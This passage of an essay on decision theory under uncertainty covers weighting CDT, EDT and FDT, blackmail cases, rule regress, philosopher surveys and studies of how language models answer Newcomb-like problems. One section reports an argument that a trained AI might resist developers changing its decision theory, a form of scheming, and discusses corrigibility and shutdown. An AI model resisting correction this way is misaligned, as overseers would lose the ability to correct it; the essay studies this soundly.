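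The figure of one third requires the CDT agent to be certain that the instance will reject the patch, which is just one of the cases that Soares and Fallenstein allow. If the agent gives rejection a probability of r, the threshold falls to r / (2 + r), which is one fifth when r is one half. The figure also requires the agent to weigh theories only when it decides about its own code, and otherwise to deal with blackmailers as CDT advises. If it also weighed theories when the demand arrived, it might refuse to pay without any patch.

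The researcher must also foresee the agent's doubts about CDT. A researcher who expected the agent to follow CDT throughout would release the virus whatever the agent did, and the patch would then be a bad choice even under FDT. Finally, the calculation assumes that a dollar is equally valuable under both theories and that losing $100 million is twice as bad as losing $50 million.

The threshold also varies with the demand. If the researcher demands d million dollars, the patch is worth d million under FDT and loses 150 − d million under CDT. The agent installs it only if its credence in FDT is above 1 − d/150, which is about 93% for a demand of $10 million. A blackmailer who knew that an agent had 40% credence in FDT could safely demand anything below $90 million, so weighting reduces what blackmailers can take but does not stop them.

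### A common scale of value

Stakes are hard to compare across ethical theories. For example, there is no obvious common scale for a theory that counts only lives saved and one that forbids killing. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that decision theories are much easier to compare. A decision theory tells an agent how to act on its values, not what to value, so CDT and EDT should assign the same value to each outcome. They differ only in the probabilities they use.

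This shared scale has large consequences for altruists. Suppose that in a version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease and the opaque box may hold ten. With a perfect predictor, taking one box saves nine more lives than taking both under EDT and one fewer under CDT, so an agent that weights the theories takes one box if its credence in EDT is above 10%. Now suppose that 1,000 people in distant places face the same choice and will all choose alike. Taking one box now saves 9,000 more lives under EDT but still one fewer under CDT, so the threshold falls to 1 in 9,001. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that uncertain altruists should generally follow EDT, even if they think CDT is much more likely to be correct. They extend the argument to FDT, which can also take account of distant agents' decisions.

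MacAskill and colleagues answer the objection that a common scale favours EDT from the outset with a case in which it favours CDT. An agent chooses between boxes whose money will go to charity, while its evil twin makes the same choice for half the amounts and gives the money to a cause that undoes the charity's work. Under EDT, the twin's gains cancel half of the agent's and reduce the stakes to $4,800, while the stakes under CDT remain $10,000. The case shows that the scale itself is not biased, although in a large universe the stakes may still usually be higher under EDT.

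A more troubling objection is that weighting lets a theory with very little credence control a decision when the stakes under that theory are enormous. Yudkowsky raised a version of this in a comment on MacAskill's forum post *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem* (2013), asking whether weighting would leave almost anyone open to "Pascal's mugging", in which someone gets an agent to hand over money by promising a vast but very unlikely reward. MacAskill replied that someone who avoids this by limiting value in their decision theory should put a similar limit on the rule for weighing theories. That seems right, but a limit strict enough to stop the mugger might also weaken the argument about distant altruists, since both multiply a small probability by a huge stake.

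### What justifies weighting

A weighted average is a natural way to handle uncertainty about facts, but extending it to uncertainty about decision theory requires an argument. In *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, MacAskill (2016) only briefly motivates taking such uncertainty into account and mainly explores what would follow from doing so.

*The Evidentialist's Wager* offers a fuller defence. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is 99% accurate and the transparent box is empty. According to CDT, taking one box is as good as taking both, while according to EDT it is better by $980,000. An agent with 90% credence in CDT therefore has nothing to lose by taking one box and, if EDT is correct, a lot to gain. If the transparent box instead holds $980,000, the two options are equally good according to EDT, and taking both is better according to CDT. It seems reasonable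 to take one box in the first case and both in the second, but neither theory alone gives a reason for both choices. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that this shows only that uncertainty between the theories should affect the choice, and doesn't settle by how much.

Their evidence for weighing stakes comes from judgements about cases. Suppose the transparent box holds a stick of gum and the opaque box may hold enough medicine to save a million lives. Many people would leave the gum. If the transparent box instead holds medicine for a million people, and the opaque box may hold the same amount plus a stick of gum, taking both boxes seems better, although EDT still recommends taking one. MacAskill and colleagues also report an experiment in which people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for EDT.

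Yudkowsky explained these judgements differently. He argued that people cannot really imagine being certain that the predictor is right, and that even a small doubt makes it foolish to risk a million lives for gum. In his thesis, MacAskill answers this kind of objection by replacing the gum with the lives of ten thousand children, which does not change his judgement. This does not settle the matter, because EDT itself recommends taking both boxes in the second case if the predictor is wrong just over 0.5% of the time, even with ten thousand lives in place of the gum. People's judgements are therefore weak evidence that they weigh decision theories.

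Robert Nozick, who noticed in the 1990s that these judgements depend on the stakes, concluded instead that CDT and EDT both have authority, and that the weight given to each measures how much authority it has. MacAskill objects that Nozick gives no reason to choose any particular weights, whereas credences supply them. The disagreement affects whether argument can change what an agent does. Under MacAskill's rule, a good argument for FDT increases FDT's influence over the agent's next choice, but under Nozick's it does so only if it shows that FDT has more authority than the agent had thought.

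These arguments would not change the behavior of an agent whose code applies only CDT. It would use CDT to evaluate installing the weighting rule, see that the rule would lead it to accept the patch, and count that as a $50 million loss. The arguments can affect only an agent that already weighs theories or lets its judgements guide its choices.

The starting theory can also return through the weighting rule itself, which has a causal and an evidential version. In an example from MacAskill's thesis, Sophie has 51% credence in EDT and 49% in CDT. Before she acts, she is almost certain that the opaque box holds the means to save two million lives. The transparent box holds the means to save one million. Under both theories, taking one box is worth about two million lives. Taking both is worth about one million under EDT and three million under CDT. But Sophie also regards what typical people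 do in such problems as evidence about which theory is correct, and she considers herself typical. If she takes both boxes, her credence in CDT will rise to 60%. The two versions of the rule value taking both boxes as follows:

Causal version = 0.51 × 1 million + 0.49 × 3 million = 1.98 million lives

Evidential version = 0.40 × 1 million + 0.60 × 3 million = 2.2 million lives

The causal version uses Sophie's current credences, because her act cannot affect which theory is correct, and recommends taking one box. The evidential version uses the credences she would have after acting and recommends taking both. Such cases are rare, but they show that two agents who agree to weigh theories may still weigh them differently because they started with different theories.

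### Rules for choosing between rules

An agent may also doubt the weighting rule. The main rival to this rule is My Favourite Theory, under which an agent should follow the theory it thinks most likely to be correct. MacAskill and Ord (2018) argue for weighting over this rival in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* But an agent that is not fully convinced seems to need a further rule for choosing between the two, then another for doubts about that rule, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume for their argument that it has a solution.

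In some cases, an endless series of rules still gives a definite answer. Suppose an agent has 40% credence in FDT. Weighting values the patch at $10 million, while My Favourite Theory adopts CDT's figure of −$50 million. At every level, the agent has 90% credence in weighting and 10% in My Favourite Theory. At the next level, weighting therefore gives 0.9 × $10 million − 0.1 × $50 million, or $4 million. My Favourite Theory now follows weighting, the more likely of the two rules below it, and gives $10 million. The figures continue like this:

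| Level | Weighting | My Favourite Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for choosing between CDT and FDT | $10 million | −$50 million |
| Next level | $4 million | $10 million |
| Next level | $4.6 million | $4 million |
| Next level | $4.54 million | $4.6 million |

The figures approach about $4.5 million, so the agent should install the patch even though it never becomes certain of any rule.

Other rules prevent this kind of compromise. Suppose the agent has 99% credence in weighting at every level, and 1% in a cautious rule, under which an act's value is the lowest figure from the level below. The cautious rule always gives −$50 million, and the weighted figure moves 1% of the way towards that at each level. After nineteen further levels, the weighted figure for the patch is also negative, and it keeps falling towards −$50 million. A rule the agent considers very unlikely can therefore determine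 its decision. An agent could avoid this by giving such rules no credence, but then no argument could ever persuade it of them.

In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney argues that the regress forces us to accept at least one principle that applies to agents whether or not they believe it. He proposes the enkratic principle, roughly that agents should do what they judge they ought to do. This principle would justify closing the gap between the theory an agent believes and the theory it runs, but it would not close the gap in a machine whose code ignored it. Even a machine that is unsure about every rule at every level needs some part that turns its calculations into an act, and that part works the same way whether or not the machine has judged it correct.

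### When a theory advises against thinking further

MacAskill and colleagues imagine a book sent back from the year 10,000, when people have discovered the correct decision theory and can explain it so clearly that everyone is convinced. An agent about to choose between the boxes of medicine can read it for $5. EDT and CDT both recommend saving the $5, though EDT then recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both. Yet refusing to buy the book seems reckless with lives at stake.

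An agent that weighs theories would buy a book that reveals whether FDT is correct. In Retro Blackmail, an agent with 40% credence in FDT expects to gain $10 million by installing the patch now. If it read the book first, it would install the patch only if it learned that FDT was correct, for an expected gain of 0.4 × $100 million, or $40 million. The book is therefore worth up to $30 million to the agent.

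CDT can recommend reflection for its own reasons. It favours checking calculations for mistakes, because correcting them helps the agent get what it wants by CDT's standard. It can even recommend listening to an argument against CDT, regardless of whether the argument is right. Suppose an agent acts on its judgements and cannot rewrite itself, and a reliable predictor will examine it tomorrow. If a lecture tonight would persuade the agent of FDT, CDT advises it to go, because the predictor would then be likely to fill box B. This is much the same reason that Parfit's man should take the drug. If the predictor examined the agent yesterday, CDT advises it to stay at home, as it did after Monday's prediction. Before Retro Blackmail, again regardless of whether the lecturer is right, a CDT agent might pay almost $50 million to miss the lecture, and an FDT agent might pay almost $100 million to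 miss an equally persuasive lecture in favour of CDT.

But an agent that trusts its own judgement cannot easily plan to avoid a good argument. If Ruth learns that a lecture would convince her by sound reasoning, she has evidence that its conclusion is true and should become more confident in it before hearing the lecture. Avoiding persuasion makes more sense for an agent that expects the lecturer to mislead it, or one programmed to count being persuaded as a loss even when the reasoning is sound.

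### Protecting a decision theory from change

An AI system in training can't avoid revision by refusing to listen to an argument, since its developers can change it directly, and training can shift which decision theory a model favours. *Decision Theory Guarding is Sufficient for Scheming* (2025) argues that a system might resist such a change for the same reason that it might resist a change to its goals. If it has a long-term goal and expects training to give it a decision theory that would pursue that goal less well by its present standard, it has a reason to keep the theory it has. The argument is theoretical, and the paper reports no case of a system doing this. The paper suggests that systems would probably start protecting their decision theories later in training than their goals, because the reasoning for doing so is less obvious.

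A commenter objected that CDT agents are a poor example because they very often want to become more like EDT agents. A CDT agent would welcome training that made it take one box, provided the training came before a predictor examined it. The commenter granted that the argument still holds, since it covers only changes that the system thinks would make it less effective. Another participant said that the theory a CDT agent would choose to adopt is still very different from EDT, especially in whether it cooperates with distant agents it cannot affect. A CDT system might therefore accept training that prepared it for future predictors but resist training that made it install the patch in Retro Blackmail.

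This matters for efforts to make AI systems corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction from the people responsible for them. Someone in the discussion asked whether a corrigible system would resist being shut down and replaced by one with a different decision theory. The reply was that a system would not resist if it cooperated with every modification that people wanted. But a system whose developers had considered only corrections to its values might accept those and still resist a new decision theory.

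### Deferring to what people would endorse

In a comment on Arbital, Paul Christiano proposed an alternative system that defers to human judgement and so has a reason to change its theory. Its goal would work like the desire to choose correctly, except that the system would value people's considered judgement. If people would endorse the patch in Retro Blackmail, a CDT system that cared enough about following their judgement would install it despite the $50 million loss.

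Christiano was not convinced that a flawed interim theory would cause a catastrophe first. He said blackmail and Pascal's mugging did not seem to come up for the systems he had in mind, which choose each action by estimating whether people would approve of it. He thought that protections these systems already needed would rule out some of the stranger dangers.

Yudkowsky replied on the same Arbital page that this might only move the problem into the system's model of human judgement. His example was Pascal's mugging. The simplest rule that fits what people approved of might be to add up everyone's welfare and maximise the expected total. If someone later offered a tiny chance of an astronomically large benefit, the system would keep following that rule when people would have stopped.

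Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano were imagining systems at different stages. Christiano might have in mind a superintelligence that could study brain scans and predict people's judgements very accurately, while Yudkowsky was worried about a weaker system that people did not yet trust enough to let become superintelligent. He also thought Christiano was assuming that some other safeguard would catch a bad prediction before it did harm. Christiano answered that he was not imagining superintelligences and felt just as good about the idea for existing machine learning systems. Yudkowsky's example is the stronger point, because a goal of deferring to people helps only if the system can tell what they would say in cases unlike those it learned from.

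A system must also want to find out what people think. Neth (2025) examines the Off-Switch Game, a model in which an AI always defers to people because it is uncertain about their preferences, and gives two reasons why a real system might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might value learning but be unsure that it would learn people's actual preferences. A system that saw no reason to buy the $5 book could fail in the first way, by seeing no value in learning which decision theory people would endorse.

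If deference did work, systems that started with different theories, such as CDT and EDT, could end with the same one by deferring to the same people. Both systems would have to predict those people's judgement correctly and give it enough weight to overrule their own calculations. But if one deferred to Ruth and the other to Sam, the first would still take both boxes after an old prediction, and the second would take one.

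## What philosophers and AI models have concluded so far

Real philosophers divide in much the same way as the fictional Ruth and Sam. David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers about Newcomb's problem in the 2009 and 2020 PhilPapers Surveys. Researchers have since given the same problem to language models, which agree with each other much more than philosophers do. Good arguments could explain that agreement, but so could other causes.

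### Philosophers

In 2020, 1,785 philosophers completed the survey, 23% of those invited. Of these, 714 skipped Newcomb's problem or said they didn't know it well enough to answer. Among the other 1,071, 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one box and 39% two boxes, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. Most of the rest were undecided or gave some other answer.

The 2009 survey covered only 99 departments, so comparing its totals with these would be misleading. Bourget and Chalmers made two narrower comparisons, one between similar groups of departments and one between the earlier and later answers of people who took part both times. Here they counted anyone who skipped the question as "other", which lowers the percentages:

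| | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar departments, one box | 21.3% | 20.1% |
| Similar departments, two boxes | 31.4% | 31.2% |
| Same people, one box | 23.1% | 21.7% |
| Same people, two boxes | 35.0% | 33.5% |

Among the people who answered both surveys, one-boxing and two-boxing each lost about one and a half percentage points to "other" over eleven years, so the gap between them barely changed. These are net figures, so the table can't show how many people changed their minds as Spohn did. If twenty people had switched in each direction, the totals would be the same. Most respondents work on other subjects and may not have thought about Newcomb's problem between the two surveys.

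In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 48 decision theorists, who have thought about Newcomb's problem more than most philosophers, answered the question about it; 73% took two boxes and 21% took one. If they were a random sample of decision theorists, the margin of error would be about 13 points, so a majority for two boxes is fairly secure. Other fields were more evenly split. Philosophers of cognitive science, for example, favoured two boxes by 36% to 32%. Only specialists in aesthetics and in Greek and Roman philosophy preferred one box, and those groups had 14 and 17 members.

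Studying decision theory may persuade people to take two boxes. But people who already find two-boxing obvious may be more likely to enter a field where it is the usual view, and students may pick it up from their teachers. The survey can't separate these explanations.

LessWrong users, who have also argued about the problem for years, reached the opposite view. In a 2013 survey of more than 1,000 of them, one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing. If one answer is correct, at least one of the two groups favors the wrong one despite long familiarity with the arguments.

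The surveys also recorded which choice respondents favored, not which decision theory they accepted. Spohn takes one box but still considers himself a causal decision theorist, so a one-boxing majority would not necessarily be a majority for EDT or FDT.

### A question set for language models

In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions, now called DTBench, to test how language models reason about Newcomb-like problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes it as 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld, a decision theorist. Of these, 407 test capability, such as whether the model knows what CDT recommends in a particular case, and have correct answers. A second expert checked every answer, and random guessing would get 40% right. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model would take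 one box, and have no agreed answer. Having both kinds of question helps researchers tell a model that rejects EDT from one that misunderstands it.

Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with higher capability scores were more likely to favour one-boxing. So were models that did better on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, and on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

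Better understanding of individual cases doesn't fully explain why more capable models tend to side with EDT. The researchers tested whether all models lean slightly towards EDT and more capable ones just apply that preference more accurately. They compared capability and attitude questions about the same scenario, and found that a model's overall capability still helped predict whether it would side with EDT after they allowed for how well it understood the scenario.

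The link between capability scores and siding with EDT over CDT has continued in newer models. The correlation is 0.97 among Anthropic's models, 0.55 among OpenAI's, and 0.8 across all the models tested. But for Anthropic's flagship models, siding with EDT also has a 0.97 correlation with release date. Anything that changed steadily from one release to the next, including the training text, would therefore fit the data about as well as improved reasoning.

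The capability questions are now too easy to separate the best models. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right. The attitude questions are limited because EDT and FDT usually support the same answer. When asked directly, models tend to say they prefer FDT or an updateless theory to ordinary EDT.

Some attitude questions are also hard to interpret. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* discusses one in which an AI assistant notices that Alice's program will train an agent to behave more in line with CDT than with EDT. The question is whether the assistant must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But someone who rejects CDT could still think the assistant has no duty to warn her.

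### What recent models choose

In an informal survey in early 2026, four leading American models (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4) and three leading Chinese models (Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2) all took one box in Newcomb's problem. *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing* reported the same result for an earlier group of models in June 2025.

In the smoking lesion problem, Qwen3-Max declined to give a personal answer and the other six chose to smoke, although Kimi was not very confident. FDT recommends taking one box and smoking, as does EDT if one accepts the tickle defence. The surveyor asked each model only a few times, and warned that the word "personal" in the questions might have affected the answers.

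The surveyor also asked about a version of Newcomb's problem in which the possible prize in box B was $1,001 and not $1,000,000. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes, and Gemini became much less confident. The surveyor suspected that models that switched had been following the money and not a principle. But if the predictor is 99% accurate, EDT itself recommends switching:

One box = 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99

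Two boxes = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

FDT gives the same figures as EDT, and both theories favour taking one box only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek did this calculation and changed its answer. Grok reached nearly the same figures but still took one box, possibly because it was repeating a familiar answer. DeepSeek followed EDT more closely, although Grok's answer was more consistent.

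A model's answer can also depend on its estimate of what other people believe. In another informal test, Claude Fable took two boxes by default but one box when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers. Models may misjudge that consensus. When researchers asked seven language models to reproduce the views of 277 professional philosophers, the models made those views fit together more neatly than they really do, partly because they treated specialists in a field as mostly agreeing.

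Models also differ more in how they act than in what they say about Newcomb's problem. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. Six of the models, including Kimi K2.6, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and in its reasoning it tended to treat the other player as a separate agent it could not influence, as in CDT.

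Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time when the similarity was 80%, but this fell to zero at higher levels. Neither CDT nor EDT would recommend that pattern. GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine models, mixed the two moves at every level. Several of these models are small, so some of the variation may come from weaker reasoning rather than different views about choice.

### Training Kimi against copies of itself

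An experiment from August 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, tested whether rewarding a model's choices in games would change its views about decision theory. The experimenters wrote 32 prompts, each describing a prisoner's dilemma between Kimi K2.6 and a copy of itself. In one, two stallholders at a fair must each decide whether to hold the standard price or slash it, and each knows that the other is the same model reading the same instructions. The points for Kimi are:

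| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Kimi defects | 2 | 0 |

Cooperating therefore takes one point from Kimi and gives its copy two. At the first step of training, Kimi wavered on the stallholder prompt but finally held its price, reasoning that its copy would do the same.

At each step, Kimi answered every prompt 16 times. The experimenters graded each answer by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. Training then made answers more likely if their grade was above the group's average and less likely if it was below. If k of the 16 answers cooperate, the grades are:

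Grade for cooperating = 2 × (k − 1)/15 − 1

Grade for defecting = 2 × k/15

Whatever k is, defecting earns about 1.13 points more than cooperating. Some examples show what this does to the group:

| Answers that cooperate | Grade for cooperating | Grade for defecting | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 15 | 0.87 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
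| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The group does best when all 16 answers cooperate. But then every grade equals the average, so training doesn't make cooperation more likely. If a single answer defects, it gets 2 points against an average of 0.94, so training makes defection more common. In effect, the scoring compares each answer with the others while holding them fixed, just as a CDT agent holds its twin's choice fixed. It therefore favours whatever reasoning led to defection, even though a group that always defects earns nothing.

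After 70 training steps, the experimenters asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, and it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before training. On DTBench's 130 attitude questions, Kimi changed 24 answers from one that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports, and changed 2 the other way. On balance, it switched from EDT to CDT on about 32% of the questions where it had given the answer that only EDT supports. The experimenters also asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 100 times each for their preferred theory, and both chose FDT every time.

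Kimi's new view depended heavily on how the experimenters worded the question. It never said that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational before training, but said so 18 times out of 20 afterwards. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, however, it said no all 20 times, both before and after training. Its reasoning seemed to lead it to agree with most of LessWrong that cooperation is rational. Someone persuaded by an argument for CDT would probably have answered both questions the same way.

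The change in Kimi's answers is far too large to be chance. But all the answers after training came from a single trained version of one model, so they don't show how reliably such training would change others. The experimenters also simplified the games to make an effect easier to find. They think developers are very unlikely to train a commercial model on exact twin dilemmas. Other training that involves several agents might push models towards CDT more weakly, but there could be far more of it. The experimenters also think developers might be able to reverse the effect easily with further training.

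In the experiment, the change came from training, which was neither instrumental self-modification nor philosophical revision. Kimi didn't choose the change, and it would have been a bad choice by the standards of CDT or EDT. A pair of copies made after training would get 0 each by defecting and 1 each by cooperating, so even a CDT agent deciding in advance would make them cooperate, as in Soares and Fallenstein's example. The experimenters didn't give Kimi a new argument either. Training made some lines of reasoning more common because they led to choices that earned more points, whether or not the reasoning was sound. The rewards applied only to Kimi's choices in games, but its stated beliefs about decision theory also changed.

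### Models that edit their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models edit their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted new instructions, tested them in conversations, and then either adopted them or declared that it was finished. Stroganov ran this 54 times, sometimes telling the models to make themselves happier or better and sometimes giving them no goal.

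Whether a model stopped depended more on the model than on its goal. The two Claude models declared themselves finished in every run, while GPT-4o did so in 11%. All six models kept returning to values such as honesty, clarity and curiosity.

These results bear only indirectly on decision theory. Stroganov's models edited their instructions but not the underlying networks, and their task was not to choose between decision theories. A model that stops editing may have reached a fixed point, or it may just tend to stop early. The study suggests that the starting model strongly affects how self-editing goes, but Stroganov measured the content of the prompts and not how the edited models behaved.

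### Telling the causes of agreement apart

Models might agree about decision theory because they recognise good arguments, because they learned from the same text, because training rewarded the same choices, or because they deliberately modified themselves. The studies differ in which of these causes they can detect:

| Evidence | Good argument | Shared training text | Reward during training | Deliberate self-modification |
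|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhilPapers surveys | Can't separate it from teaching and choice of field | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |
| DTBench and the early 2026 survey | Can't separate it from text or reward | Can't separate it from argument or reward | Can't separate it from argument or text | No |
| Kimi experiment | No | No | Yes | No |
| Stroganov's study | No | No | No | Yes, but only for edits to instructions |

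The experiment by Kundu and colleagues can show whether a model's choices respond to similarity, but not which of the four causes made them do so.

To separate the causes, researchers could train several versions of one model, varying the training text first. They would train some versions on a collection in which most writers favour taking one box, and others on a collection with the same arguments in which most writers favour taking two. If the versions ended up with different views, the number of writers who held each view would have influenced them, since the arguments were the same.

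The researchers would then vary the reward. Half the versions from each collection would play twin dilemmas with Kimi's scoring. The other half would play the same games, but every answer would receive its group's average grade, and training would compare whole groups with each other. In a group of 16, each additional cooperative answer raises the average by one sixteenth of a point, so this scoring rewards cooperation. Each of the four combinations of text and reward would need several separate training runs, because even thousands of answers from one trained model are evidence about only that model.

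Next, the researchers would ask each version which theory it favours, show it some arguments and ask again. Some arguments would contain a planted mistake that both one-boxers and two-boxers recognise, such as a wrong calculation or a false statement about what the predictor knows. The theories would have invented names to make it harder for a model to recall which one is popular. If good argument leads agents to agree, versions with different starting views should move closer together after reading the sound arguments but not after the flawed ones.

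Finally, each version would choose a program to play more twin dilemmas in its place. One program always cooperates, one always defects, and one cooperates only with copies made after the choice. A CDT agent would choose the third program and an EDT agent would choose the first, even though neither had heard a new argument. The researchers would also ask whether each version still believed its original theory.

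The four causes predict different results:

| Cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Good argument | Versions with different views move closer after sound arguments but not flawed ones |
| Shared training text | Versions favour the theory that was more popular in their text |
| Reward during training | Versions with the same text differ according to how the games were scored |
| Deliberate self-modification | Versions choose a new program when they calculate that it pays, and CDT versions treat older and newer copies differently |

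The causes might also work together. For example, a model might follow an argument for FDT only if it had learned from its training text to think about copies and predictors. The researchers should therefore also give each version DTBench's capability questions, so that they don't mistake a failure to understand an argument for a reasoned rejection of it. Training a large model from scratch four or more times would be expensive, and a small one might not understand the arguments. A cheaper option could be to train an existing model further on the two collections, although its original training text would still influence the result.

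Researchers could also test the arguments on people by giving students who have never heard of Newcomb's problem the same arguments in different orders, and recording each student's answer before, immediately after and several years later. Unlike the PhilPapers totals, these records would show how many people changed their minds and in which direction.
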